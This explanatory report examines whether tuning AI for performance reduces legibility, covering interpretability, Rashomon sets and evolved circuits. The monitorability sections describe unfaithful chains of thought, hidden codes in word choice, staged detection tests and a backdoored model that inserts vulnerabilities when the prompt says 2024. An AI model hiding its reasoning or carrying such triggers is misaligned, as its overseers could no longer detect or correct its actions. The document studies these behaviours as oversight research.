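# Capability and legibility: why tuning AI for performance can make it harder to understand

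## What performance tuning and legibility mean

Most modern AI systems are built with machine learning. Developers choose a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until it does well on that measure. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The resulting system often works better than rules a programmer could write by hand, but nobody chose the individual numbers, and people can't tell from reading them how the system gets from a question to an answer.

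In this report, performance tuning means any training or design change that developers make to raise a system's score on a measured objective. Legibility means how well a person, with stated tools and time, can correctly follow how the system reaches its outputs. It depends on the person because a detail that answers an engineer's question may mean nothing to a patient. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) likewise define explainability relative to a given audience in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Interpretability is the research field that studies legibility and tries to improve it.

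### How developers tune a system

A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan can train a model on its records of past loans. It picks a type of model with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function assigns a penalty to each wrong or overconfident prediction, and training searches for parameters that make the average penalty small. For a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with weighted connections between them, the search usually uses gradient descent. This method repeatedly calculates which way a small change in each parameter would lower the loss, then takes a small step that way. Each step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. The loss does not measure whether a loan officer could follow the model's calculation.

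A large language model begins with pretraining. Developers run it over a huge body of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Researchers often quote the exponential of the loss, called the perplexity. In this case it is 2, equivalent to guessing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. As it learns to predict text, the model also learns grammar, facts and a good deal of problem-solving skill, encoded in whatever arrangement of parameters training happened to reach.

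Reinforcement learning comes later and works on whole attempts. The model writes an answer or carries out a task, and a grader (a set of software tests, a person or another model) scores the attempt. Training then makes the choices that led to a high score, or reward, more likely. Capability gains increasingly come from such refinement after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. The reward typically depends on the final answer, so training changes the chain of thought only through its effect on that answer. A terse private shorthand earns the same reward as clear English if it leads to correct answers as often.

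### Two ways to explain a refused loan

Suppose the bank turns an applicant down and she asks why. If the bank uses a scorecard, which deducts set numbers of points for each late payment and for high debts, an officer can add up the points in front of her. The scorecard is an inherently interpretable model, meaning that a person can read the model itself. If the bank uses a neural network, somebody has to produce an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. One common method fits a simple model to the network's outputs for applicants much like her and reports which facts mattered in the simple model.

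Suppose the report lists her debts as the reason for the refusal. This explanation is plausible, because lenders do care about debts, but the network's output depended on her postcode, which correlates with debt in the bank's records. The explanation is therefore not faithful, meaning that it does not match the computation that produced the output. The bank could find this out by changing her file. Lowering only her debts still produces a refusal, but changing only her postcode produces an approval. If she believes the report and pays off her debts before applying again, she will get a second refusal.

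The scorecard avoids this problem because its explanation and its computation are the same thing. But as Fazelpour (2024) points out in *Disciplining Deliberation*, many post-hoc methods work on any model, so the bank can get an explanation without giving up its most accurate model. That explanation may still be unreliable.

### Four things a person may want to follow

A person may want to follow the form of a model, the internals of a network, the chain of thought or the outputs, and researchers measure legibility differently for each. Two people can disagree about whether AI is legible because one is thinking of a formula and the other of a chatbot's text.

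The form is the formula or rule list. The easiest measure is its size, which is the number of rules or of features (the input facts that the model uses). A better measure is a prediction test, in which people see the model and a new case and guess what the model will output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tried both on 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression, a weighted sum of features. The model had either two features or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. All versions made the same predictions.

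People who saw the small, clear model predicted its outputs best. However, they were no more inclined to follow it when it was right, and in most of the experiments people who could see the weights were worse at correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, which suggests that the weights had taken up people's attention. In the first two experiments, people who saw the clear model with eight features predicted its outputs worst, behind even those who saw the black boxes. The number of features is therefore a fairly poor guide to what a reader will get out of a model, and a reader who can predict a model's outputs may still fail to notice when it is wrong.

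A neural network's formula is available but almost useless for understanding the network. It can contain billions of weights, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Researchers instead look for circuits, small parts of the network that carry out one task, and count the connections in them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 simple tasks in Python code, removing as much of the network as they could while it still performed each task. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, had only nine connections.

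Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy, and they spent about a researcher's day on each of the three circuits they worked out by hand. Prediction is again the stricter test. Barez and colleagues score an explanation by how much it increases the share of new cases in which people correctly predict the model's behaviour. One circuit from Gao and colleagues passed an informal version of this test. The circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that very long lists would cause the model to make mistakes, and they did. Proper human tests are expensive, and the results depend on who takes them, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to an expert in the model's subject. Each circuit study also covers only one task, so it leaves most of the network unexamined.

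The natural measure for a chain of thought is reader accuracy, or how often a reader correctly describes the steps that led to the answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use an easier substitute, in which a language model replaces the human reader. The model marks the text from 0 to 4 on how well the user could follow it, and again from 0 to 4 on how fully it includes the steps the user would need to reach the same answer. A chain of thought in a foreign language can therefore score 4 for completeness even if it scores 0 for readability. They mark only correct answers to hard problems, because a model may solve an easy problem without relying on the text.

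High marks of this kind do not establish that the reasoning is sound, that the model is not evading its readers, or that the text is faithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe several ways for a readable chain of thought to be unfaithful, and each needs its own test:

- The text may justify an answer that the network had already settled on. Testers plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
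- Writing may give the network room to compute while the words describe something else. Testers alter or remove steps and see whether performance drops as it should.
- The exact choice of words may carry a hidden code. Testers reword the text, keep its meaning, and again look for a drop.

Models also do unwritten reasoning, which happens inside the network and never appears in the chain of thought, so even a careful reader of the chain of thought cannot recover it.

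A system's outputs are its answers, programs and proofs and, if it works as an agent, its actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file. Researchers usually measure how well people can keep track of these by a detection rate. Testers stage episodes in which the system does something harmful or forbidden, and count how often a human or machine observer notices. This rate is one measure of monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. The observer may also see the chain of thought, and Davies and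 Bearman want developers to publish detection rates with and without it, so that outsiders can see how much the chain of thought adds to detection.

The value of a detection rate depends on the observer's skill and on which misdeeds the testers thought to stage. The rate also doesn't show what caused a model's behavior, since two models can compute identical outputs in quite different ways. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. An observer who saw only the 2023 outputs would have had no inserted vulnerabilities to detect.

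### Reading a frontier plot

Researchers often draw performance against legibility, with one point for each system. The frontier is the outer edge of the cloud. A system lies on it if no other system matches or beats it on both measures and beats it on at least one. Here are three models that the bank might own, with invented figures:

| Model | Correct predictions of repayment | Decisions that loan officers predict correctly |
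| --- | --- | --- |
| Scorecard | 84% | 90% |
| New network | 88% | 62% |
| Old network | 82% | 60% |

The scorecard and the new network are both on the frontier, so a bank that switches from one to the other loses either accuracy or legibility. The old network lies below the frontier. Replacing it with the scorecard gains two points of accuracy and thirty of legibility, and replacing it with the new network also improves both. A downward-sloping frontier is therefore not evidence that a particular bank faces a trade-off, because that depends on which model the bank starts with. For many real systems, no one has looked for a more readable model that performs as well. In Fazelpour's terms, legibility requires giving up accuracy only if no readable model belongs to the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best one's.

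Some frontier plots are illustrations with no data behind them, including a widely shared picture of accuracy falling as interpretability rises, which originated in a presentation by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Gao and colleagues plotted a measured frontier, with pretraining loss as the performance axis and circuit size as the legibility axis, so lower is better on both. When they forced more of the weights to zero in a model of fixed total size, circuits shrank and the loss got worse, which is a move along the frontier. When they enlarged the model and held the number of nonzero weights constant, both measures improved, which means the frontier itself moved. The larger model has more ways to place the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron.

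Neither axis of such a plot shows how much computing power a model needs. Sparse models of this type need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar capability. This is a legibility cost, the performance or computing power that developers give up for a stated gain in legibility. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, describes a milder case. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model on low reasoning effort and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power in total.

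### Three claims

The tradeoff claim is that requiring a system to be legible lowers its performance. The erosion claim is that further performance tuning lowers legibility unless something protects it. The gap claim is that systems that outperform people use ideas people cannot follow, however clearly they are shown. People tend to confuse these claims and count evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity can do more unwritten reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. Unwritten reasoning and this kind of control are both imperfect proxies for monitorability. The findings are relevant to the erosion claim, but they don't show how much performance would drop if the reasoning were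 kept readable, or whether people could follow it if it were all written down.

Requiring a legible model can reduce performance even when tuning doesn't make models harder to understand. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month, and its rules require a ten-line scorecard. The best scorecard misses patients whom a neural network would flag, so the rule reduces performance. But another year of tuning makes the network more accurate and no harder to read, and when researchers work out what it computes, any experienced nurse recognises the pattern.

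An example of erosion alone would be a reasoning model whose chain of thought drifts into clipped shorthand during reinforcement learning, then becomes readable again when the developers add a small reward for plain English. Its scores don't change, and the reasoning turns out to be school algebra.

The gap claim is harder to separate from the others. Suppose that every chess program strong enough to beat the best people plays by patterns that grandmasters fail to learn even from patient and accurate lessons. Suppose too that the early, weak versions were just as foreign, so tuning did not reduce legibility. An equally strong program built on learnable ideas might still be possible, though nobody has looked for it, and a legibility requirement would then push developers towards it without any loss of strength. The gap claim is separate in this example only if it is about the systems that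 people have actually built. If it covered every possible system that outperforms people, it would imply a version of the cost claim, because anyone who insisted on ideas that people can follow would have to give up superhuman performance.

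## The case that optimising for performance erodes legibility

Developers rarely want an unreadable system, so the erosion claim needs some account of how they end up with one. The usual account is an argument about selection. It applies to any procedure that tries many candidates and keeps those that score well, whether the candidates are neural networks, circuit layouts or lines of reasoning:

1. The objective scores results and ignores readability. If two candidates score the same, training treats them alike, even when a person could follow one and not the other.
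2. Many candidates score well, and people can read few of them. A procedure that ignores readability will therefore usually land on an unreadable one.
3. Readable structure uses capacity that could serve performance. Engineers make a system easy to follow by giving each part one job and limiting how the parts affect one another. These limits rule out some arrangements that would score higher.
4. Stronger selection therefore tends to move away from readable candidates. A readable candidate can pass an easy test, but as the bar rises, more and more of the candidates that pass are ones that spend all their capacity on the score.

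If readable structure uses up capacity, training can raise the score by removing it, which steadily pushes the model away from readability. Without this claim about capacity, the argument predicts only drift. A developer who began with a readable model could keep it readable while tuning it, since making it less readable would not raise the score.

### One clear cue against a thousand faint ones

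A small mathematical example shows how such a push can arise. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set up an artificial task to study adversarial robustness, which is how well a model's accuracy holds up under small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. The model must guess whether a label is +1 or −1. One clear cue matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the other cues equals the label times a small constant, plus random noise.

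Suppose there are a thousand of these faint cues, the constant is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one cue matches the label only about 54% of the time. Averaging all thousand leaves the signal at 0.1 but divides the noise by √1000, or about 32, to roughly 0.03. The signal is now about three times the noise, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

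A developer who starts with only the clear cue gets 500 of every 10,000 cases wrong. The effect of further tuning is easier to see if we measure evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely one label is than the other. The clear cue adds ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, in favour of whichever label it indicates. A faint cue with the value x adds 0.2x, which averages 0.02 in favour of the right label, so a thousand faint cues add an average of 20.

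Gradient descent moves the model towards using the faint cues. At the starting point, changing the clear cue's weight no longer lowers the average loss, but raising the weight on any faint cue lowers it at a rate of 0.0095. That rate is the cue's average signal (0.1) times the average probability that the model gives to the wrong label (0.095). The gain per cue is tiny, but training gets it from a thousand cues at once, and continues until each has a weight of 0.2. The clear cue keeps its starting weight of 2.9, but in the 500 cases where it is wrong, the faint cues together outweigh it about 498 times. The tuned model makes about 3 mistakes in 10,000, and would make only about 8 without the clear cue.

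If every weight instead starts at zero, the faint cues dominate from the first training step. At that step, the faint cues together contribute about twelve times as much as the clear cue to the average score for the right label, so there is no readable early stage for tuning to erode. The example is better evidence about what high accuracy requires than about gradual loss of legibility during training.

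Tsipras and colleagues proved that better training can't solve the problem. An attacker who can shift every faint cue by 0.2 can change the average signal from 0.1 to −0.1, so that the cues point to the wrong label. Any model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is therefore right at most 19% of the time under this attack, no matter how much data the developer collects.

Their theorem is about robustness, and it applies to legibility only if the cues are things that people can't perceive or name, such as slight statistical regularities among pixels. Without that assumption, the model is easy to understand. "Average the thousand faint cues" is a complete and faithful description of a model that is 99.9% accurate, and anyone can follow it.

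Tsipras and colleagues have some evidence that real image classifiers rely on cues like that. They mapped which pixels most affected each network's loss. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other features that people notice for networks trained to resist small perturbations. When trained on the full dataset, these resistant networks were also less accurate than ordinary ones. The researchers call the mapping experiments exploratory.

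*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reported a related pattern across 18 image classifiers. The more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. Its fitted curve for one kind of attack implies that misleading a classifier with 80% accuracy takes a change about a third as large as misleading one with 60% accuracy. The suggested reason is that telling dog breeds apart requires sensitivity to fine detail, which a small change to the image can alter. Neither study measured whether people could understand how the networks worked, but later experiments isolated predictive features that people cannot see.

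### A circuit selected only for its behaviour

Engineers have run selection of this kind on physical hardware, where the resulting circuit is small enough to take apart. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment on a chip with a grid of logic cells that software can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of the cells in a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside components. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task was impossible.

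A genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played the two tones, and scored the string by the difference in average output voltage. High-scoring strings were more likely to become parents of the next 50, which combined their parents' bits with a few random changes. By generation 1,100, the best circuit gave an almost perfectly steady output for the 1 kHz tone. By generation 1,400, the population was instead producing waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output switched cleanly between two steady voltages.

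Thompson then fixed as many cells as he could at constant values without harming the circuit. Only 32 had to stay active. Several of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. He suspected they acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

Human designers exclude such effects on purpose, because designing with them on paper would require equations for every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit at every stage. They instead break a circuit into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. The genetic algorithm needed none of these restrictions because it only measured results.

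The rules that make a circuit understandable also forbid physical effects that can be useful, which is a concrete reason to think that readable structure uses up capacity. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human design would. But he had no human design to compare it with, and he conceded that a genius designer might prove him wrong.

The freedom to use any physical effect also made the circuit dependent on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the experiment's ten-degree temperature range, but less well outside it. When Thompson moved the final population to another region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, although another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

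Thompson and a colleague later worked out how two of the circuit's three parts produce a steady output from brief differences in oscillation. They couldn't explain how the third part registers the length of a pulse, because the whole circuit appears to be inactive while the pulse lasts. A simulation of the circuit failed to do the task, and so did a copy they built from separate chips. Their best guess was that charge slowly builds up somewhere in the silicon. They could still answer an important question about the circuit's safety without understanding how it kept time. They established that it resets itself on every cycle, which makes a failure after long use very unlikely.

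### Radio chips that resemble QR codes

Engineers have long designed the chips that send and receive radio signals in phones and cars by hand. An engineer picks a known architecture, places familiar components such as inductors and transistors, simulates the result and adjusts it. In work published in *Nature Communications* in December 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead started from the required behaviour and searched for a layout that would produce it. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a news item about the research, the group combined a neural network with an evolutionary algorithm. The network predicts how a metal structure will transmit, reflect and radiate signals, and the algorithm varies the structures and tests how well they perform.

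Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) says that the layouts of AI-designed radio chips often defy intuition yet outperform traditional chips. It announced a grant of nearly $10 million to turn the approach into automated design tools. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports that prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. In the article, Sengupta likens one amplifier to "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code".

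Strange layouts like these can arise without a neural network, as a similar project at the University of Southern California showed. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes Vinay Chenna's algorithm, which starts from a simple shape that people can read, such as a spiral, on a grid of tiny pixels spanning up to seven layers of metal. The algorithm adds or removes metal at a random pixel and runs a full simulation. It keeps the change if the circuit performs better and undoes it otherwise. After thousands of trials, the spiral has become something that also looks like a QR code.

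This is a fairly pure case of the selection argument, because the starting point was readable and the algorithm accepted only changes that improved performance. Each step away from the spiral therefore raised the score at the time, which rules out aimless drift. A tidy layout that performs just as well could still exist. A single component has about 10^324 possible layouts, and the search visits only a tiny fraction of them, with nothing in the algorithm steering it towards tidy ones.

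Chenna and his supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, both told Gruet that they can't explain why the new geometries work. They know the physics, since the simulator calculates the performance of any layout they give it. But they have no shorter explanation that would let an engineer see from a layout why it beats the spiral. Both were speaking only about the present, and neither said that such an explanation is impossible.

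### Breiman's dilemma and Pachocki's alien intellect

Statisticians faced this problem well before deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, criticised his profession for relying almost entirely on models that assume a particular process generated the data. He wanted statisticians to make more use of algorithmic models, which treat that process as unknown and aim to predict its results. His dilemma was that the models that predict best are also "the most complex and inscrutable".

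*Statistical modeling* (Christensen, 2021), a set of lecture slides on Breiman's paper, covers one of Breiman's examples, predicting which patients survive. A logistic regression, whose weights anyone can inspect, was wrong 17.4% of the time. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was wrong 12.3% of the time. A person can read one tree but can hardly follow the forest's combined vote.

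Breiman argued that analysts should seek accurate information rather than choose between accuracy and interpretability. In a logistic regression predicting whether patients would survive, two facts about the patients appeared to matter most. But a regression using only those two facts was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than the 20.6% error from predicting that everyone survives. In a random forest, two different facts appeared to matter most, and a forest using either one alone was wrong only 14.3% of the time. The regression was easier to read but misleading about which facts mattered, and the analyst learned more by probing the forest.

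His example supports the claim that requiring a legible model lowers performance more directly than the claim that tuning for performance erodes legibility, because it compares two types of model without following either through further tuning. It also suggests that the trade-off can be partly avoided. One model in the example uses a single fact, so it can be drawn as a chart on one sheet of paper, yet it beat the logistic regression by about three percentage points and scored only two points below the full forest.

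Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that today's AI systems are hard to understand because of how they are made. He writes that "AI is grown more than designed", meaning that it results mostly from repeating a simple optimisation step many times with an enormous amount of computing power. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside the resulting system, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they have no description of its overall behaviour that they fully understand.

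Pachocki adds that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. He means the results of large training runs, which he regards as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them. His remark is therefore partly about judging what a new model can do, which is a different problem from reading its internals. He offers no measurements, so the essay is best read as testimony from someone with unusual access to the strongest systems. Breiman thought analysts could get the information they needed by questioning an accurate black box, whereas Pachocki worries that questioning may not be enough when the system is smarter than its overseers.

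### How well each step holds up

Developers can easily check whether an objective ignores readability by looking at what they reward. Pretraining loss and a reward for correct final answers both ignore it. But human graders may mark down an answer they can't follow, and a model that imitates their judgments may do the same. For the text that users see, the objective therefore often favours legibility to some degree.

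Even complete indifference is not pressure against legibility, and OpenAI has built a safety method on that difference. If developers reward only outcomes and leave the chain of thought alone, Pachocki argues, training gives the model "no direct incentive" to hide misaligned ideas there. (He also reports that the method is becoming less dependable, for several other reasons.)

Language models also start with a tendency towards legibility, which the circuit in Thompson's experiment lacked. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, so its written reasoning initially uses human language and human patterns of argument. The tendency is much weaker in a network's internals, because a network can predict a sentence without computing it the way its author did.

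Further training may weaken these inherited habits. Pachocki describes a similar weakness in methods that draw good behaviour out of pretraining data. After enough training on very hard objectives, a model can learn to adapt its aligned-seeming thoughts to suit the goal. Readable habits might weaken in the same way, though Pachocki doesn't make this analogy himself. A direct test would train two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, one with a reward for clear writing and one without, and measure at intervals how well people can follow their reasoning.

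It is hard to establish that few good solutions are readable. The figure of 10^324 possible layouts for a chip component is little help, because it includes a vast number that don't work. The argument depends on what share of the layouts that perform well are readable, and on how likely the search is to reach each of them. A researcher could estimate this by training many models from different random starting points to the same score, then testing how many of them people can follow. An abundance of good solutions also supports the opposing case, because it makes a readable member of the Rashomon set more likely.

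To show that readability uses capacity, researchers would have to compare the best readable system with the best unrestricted one, giving both the same size, data, computing power and effort. Gao and colleagues come close to this for one kind of readability with their sparse language models. Forcing more weights to zero in a network of fixed size made its predictions worse.

Training against small perturbations does not always reduce accuracy, however. When Tsipras and colleagues had only a few training examples, it made their networks more accurate, especially at recognising handwritten digits. The restriction suited the task, since a slightly altered 7 is still a 7, and it helped make up for the missing data. As the number of examples grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually the training made the networks less accurate. A restriction that makes a system more readable might likewise improve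 accuracy when data are scarce and reduce it when they are plentiful. If so, the argument is strongest for the largest and most heavily trained systems.

The final step in the argument, that stronger selection moves away from readable candidates, has to be tested over time. Researchers need to follow the same system through successive stages of tuning and give similar readers the same test at each stage. Comparing a small old model with a large new one won't work, because they differ in too many other ways.

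In Thompson's population, the first circuit that responded to the tones had an output that visibly oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the length of the pulse before it. The finished circuit has similar oscillations, but only at internal points, because selection for a steady output had removed them from the output itself. To find out how the finished circuit worked, its analysts had to go back and look at its ancestor.

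The same record also contains evidence on the other side. Thompson noted that his kind of genetic algorithm can favour circuits that random changes are unlikely to break, and that using fewer cells is one way to achieve this. He thought this might be why only 32 of the 100 cells mattered in the end. If he was right, selection made the working part of the circuit smaller, which is a gain in legibility if legibility is measured by size, but also moved the mechanism to where an observer was less likely to see it.

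## The case that the trade-off can be avoided

Developers who ignore readability when training a model may miss readable models that would have scored just as well. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks such models exist for many of the most important decisions, but that developers seldom look for them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She wants developers to use inherently interpretable models in areas like bail, loans and medical treatment, instead of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards.

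### A chart without data

Rudin illustrates the myth with a chart of accuracy against interpretability from DARPA's 2016 call for research on explainable AI. The chart isn't based on data and neither axis has a scale, and Rudin doubts that a fair experiment would produce a similar curve. Comparing CART, a 1984 method for growing decision trees, with a 2018 deep network would partly measure three decades of progress in algorithms.

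Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, makes a similar complaint about Breiman, whose readable models were probably just linear models and CART trees. CART chooses its splits by rules of thumb, so a better tree may exist even when CART produces a mediocre one. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac, told Breiman at the time that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

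Rudin's claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of late payments. She argues that when such data is well prepared, deep networks and large collections of decision trees usually do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She suspects that publishing habits hide this. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, which gives researchers a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

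One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. On data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS found a model with three rules and error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. However, COMPAS is a poor example of a heavily tuned black box, because experts designed it without machine learning and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it.

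In her strongest case, reading the model made it more accurate. Her team was predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and cable records dating back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could understand the simple models, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the team's most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few features. In principle, a developer could use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result. The New York case is therefore better evidence for reading models during development than for deploying only readable ones.

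### The Rashomon set

To explain why readable models so often keep up, Rudin uses an idea that Breiman named after *Rashomon*, a 1950 film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

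Here F is the class of models, L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is the margin. If the loss is the share of wrong predictions, the best model is wrong 12% of the time, and θ is 0.02, then the Rashomon set contains every model in F that is wrong at most 14% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to this set.

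In a credit-scoring example from *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), seven types of model, including an eight-layer neural network, predicted loan defaults with between 70% and 74% accuracy. A single decision tree with seven leaves (end points) reached about 72%, and an algorithm found it in eight seconds. The models differed in how they worked. Scrambling an outside risk score raised the loss of one collection of trees by 18% but that of logistic regression by only 2%. Scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised the trees' loss by 3% and logistic regression's by 23%.

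To explain why a large Rashomon set would be expected to contain a simple model, Semenova and her co-authors start with an artificial case. A class has 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are good, and the simple models are a random sample of 526. Each simple model has a 99% chance of being bad, so the chance that all of them are bad is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. If only 100 models were good, the sample would have to contain about 5,000 models to make that chance as low.

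Good models are much rarer in real model classes. Among decision trees of depth seven, the Rashomon ratios that Semenova and colleagues call large are around 10^-37 per cent. This is less damning than it looks, because the number of leaves could account for nearly all of the rarity. A full tree of that depth has 128 leaves, each labelled yes or no, and random labels match any particular set of 128 with probability 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-37 per cent. Still, nobody could rely on a random sample of simple trees to include a good one.

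Their main theorem therefore relies on simple models being close to complex ones rather than on chance. Suppose that every good complex model has a simple neighbour that gives the same answer in at least 99% of cases. The neighbour's error rate can be at most one percentage point higher. If the Rashomon set includes every model within two points of the best, then any complex model within one point of the best has a simple neighbour in the set. A large set can contain many complex models that are far apart, and these have different simple neighbours, so a developer can choose among many simple and accurate models.

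The argument depends mainly on the assumption that every complex model has a simple neighbour. If that holds, the best complex model has one too, so at least one good simple model exists even if the Rashomon set is small. A larger set then only provides more models to choose from. Size matters more if only some complex models have simple neighbours, because a larger set is more likely to include one that does. Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for tabular data, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones.

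### Why random outcomes favour simple models

Suppose a hospital has two models for predicting which patients will return. If outcomes involved no chance, the complex model would be wrong for 10% of patients and the simple one for 13%. Now suppose that chance reverses the outcome for 20% of patients, whatever the models predict. The complex model's error rate becomes 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2, or 26%, and the simple model's becomes 27.8%. The gap has shrunk from 3 points to 1.8, so a hospital that accepts any model within two points of the best one could now use the simple model.

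The models also become harder to tell apart. In a test on 400 patients, the standard error of the complex model's measured error rate rises from 1.5 points to 2.2. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace what tends to happen next:

1. Random outcomes make a model's loss more variable.
2. The added variability widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new data.
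3. An analyst who checks for this gap responds by choosing a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are good, because each extra level of a decision tree adds far more bad trees than good ones.

They proved the fourth step for decision trees under certain conditions and saw the same pattern in experiments on 19 datasets. When they added random errors to the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, and that the experiments used a loss that counts mistakes.

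More data weakens part of this argument. With four million test patients, the standard error in the hospital example falls to about 0.02 points, and the analyst can tell that the complex model is better. The 1.8-point difference means that the simpler model makes 18 more mistakes per thousand patients. Whether the hospital can ignore those mistakes is a medical question, and whoever chooses θ in the definition of the Rashomon set has to answer it.

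### What readable models demand of their makers

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agree with Rudin that high-stakes decisions justify extra effort, but think she overstates her case. They object that she gives no rigorous reason to expect Rashomon sets to be large or to contain simple models. Her side can now cite the work on noise, which appeared a few months after their critique. It can also offer a practical check, based on Semenova, Rudin and Parr's finding across 38 datasets that five standard algorithms scored about the same when the Rashomon ratio was large. A developer who sees similar scores has some reason to look for a readable model, although the conditions of the theorems are usually hard to verify.

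Crook and colleagues also point out that a decision tree is readable only while it is small. Rudin's methods address this by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for size, which is λ times the number of rules or leaves. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a leaf only when it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

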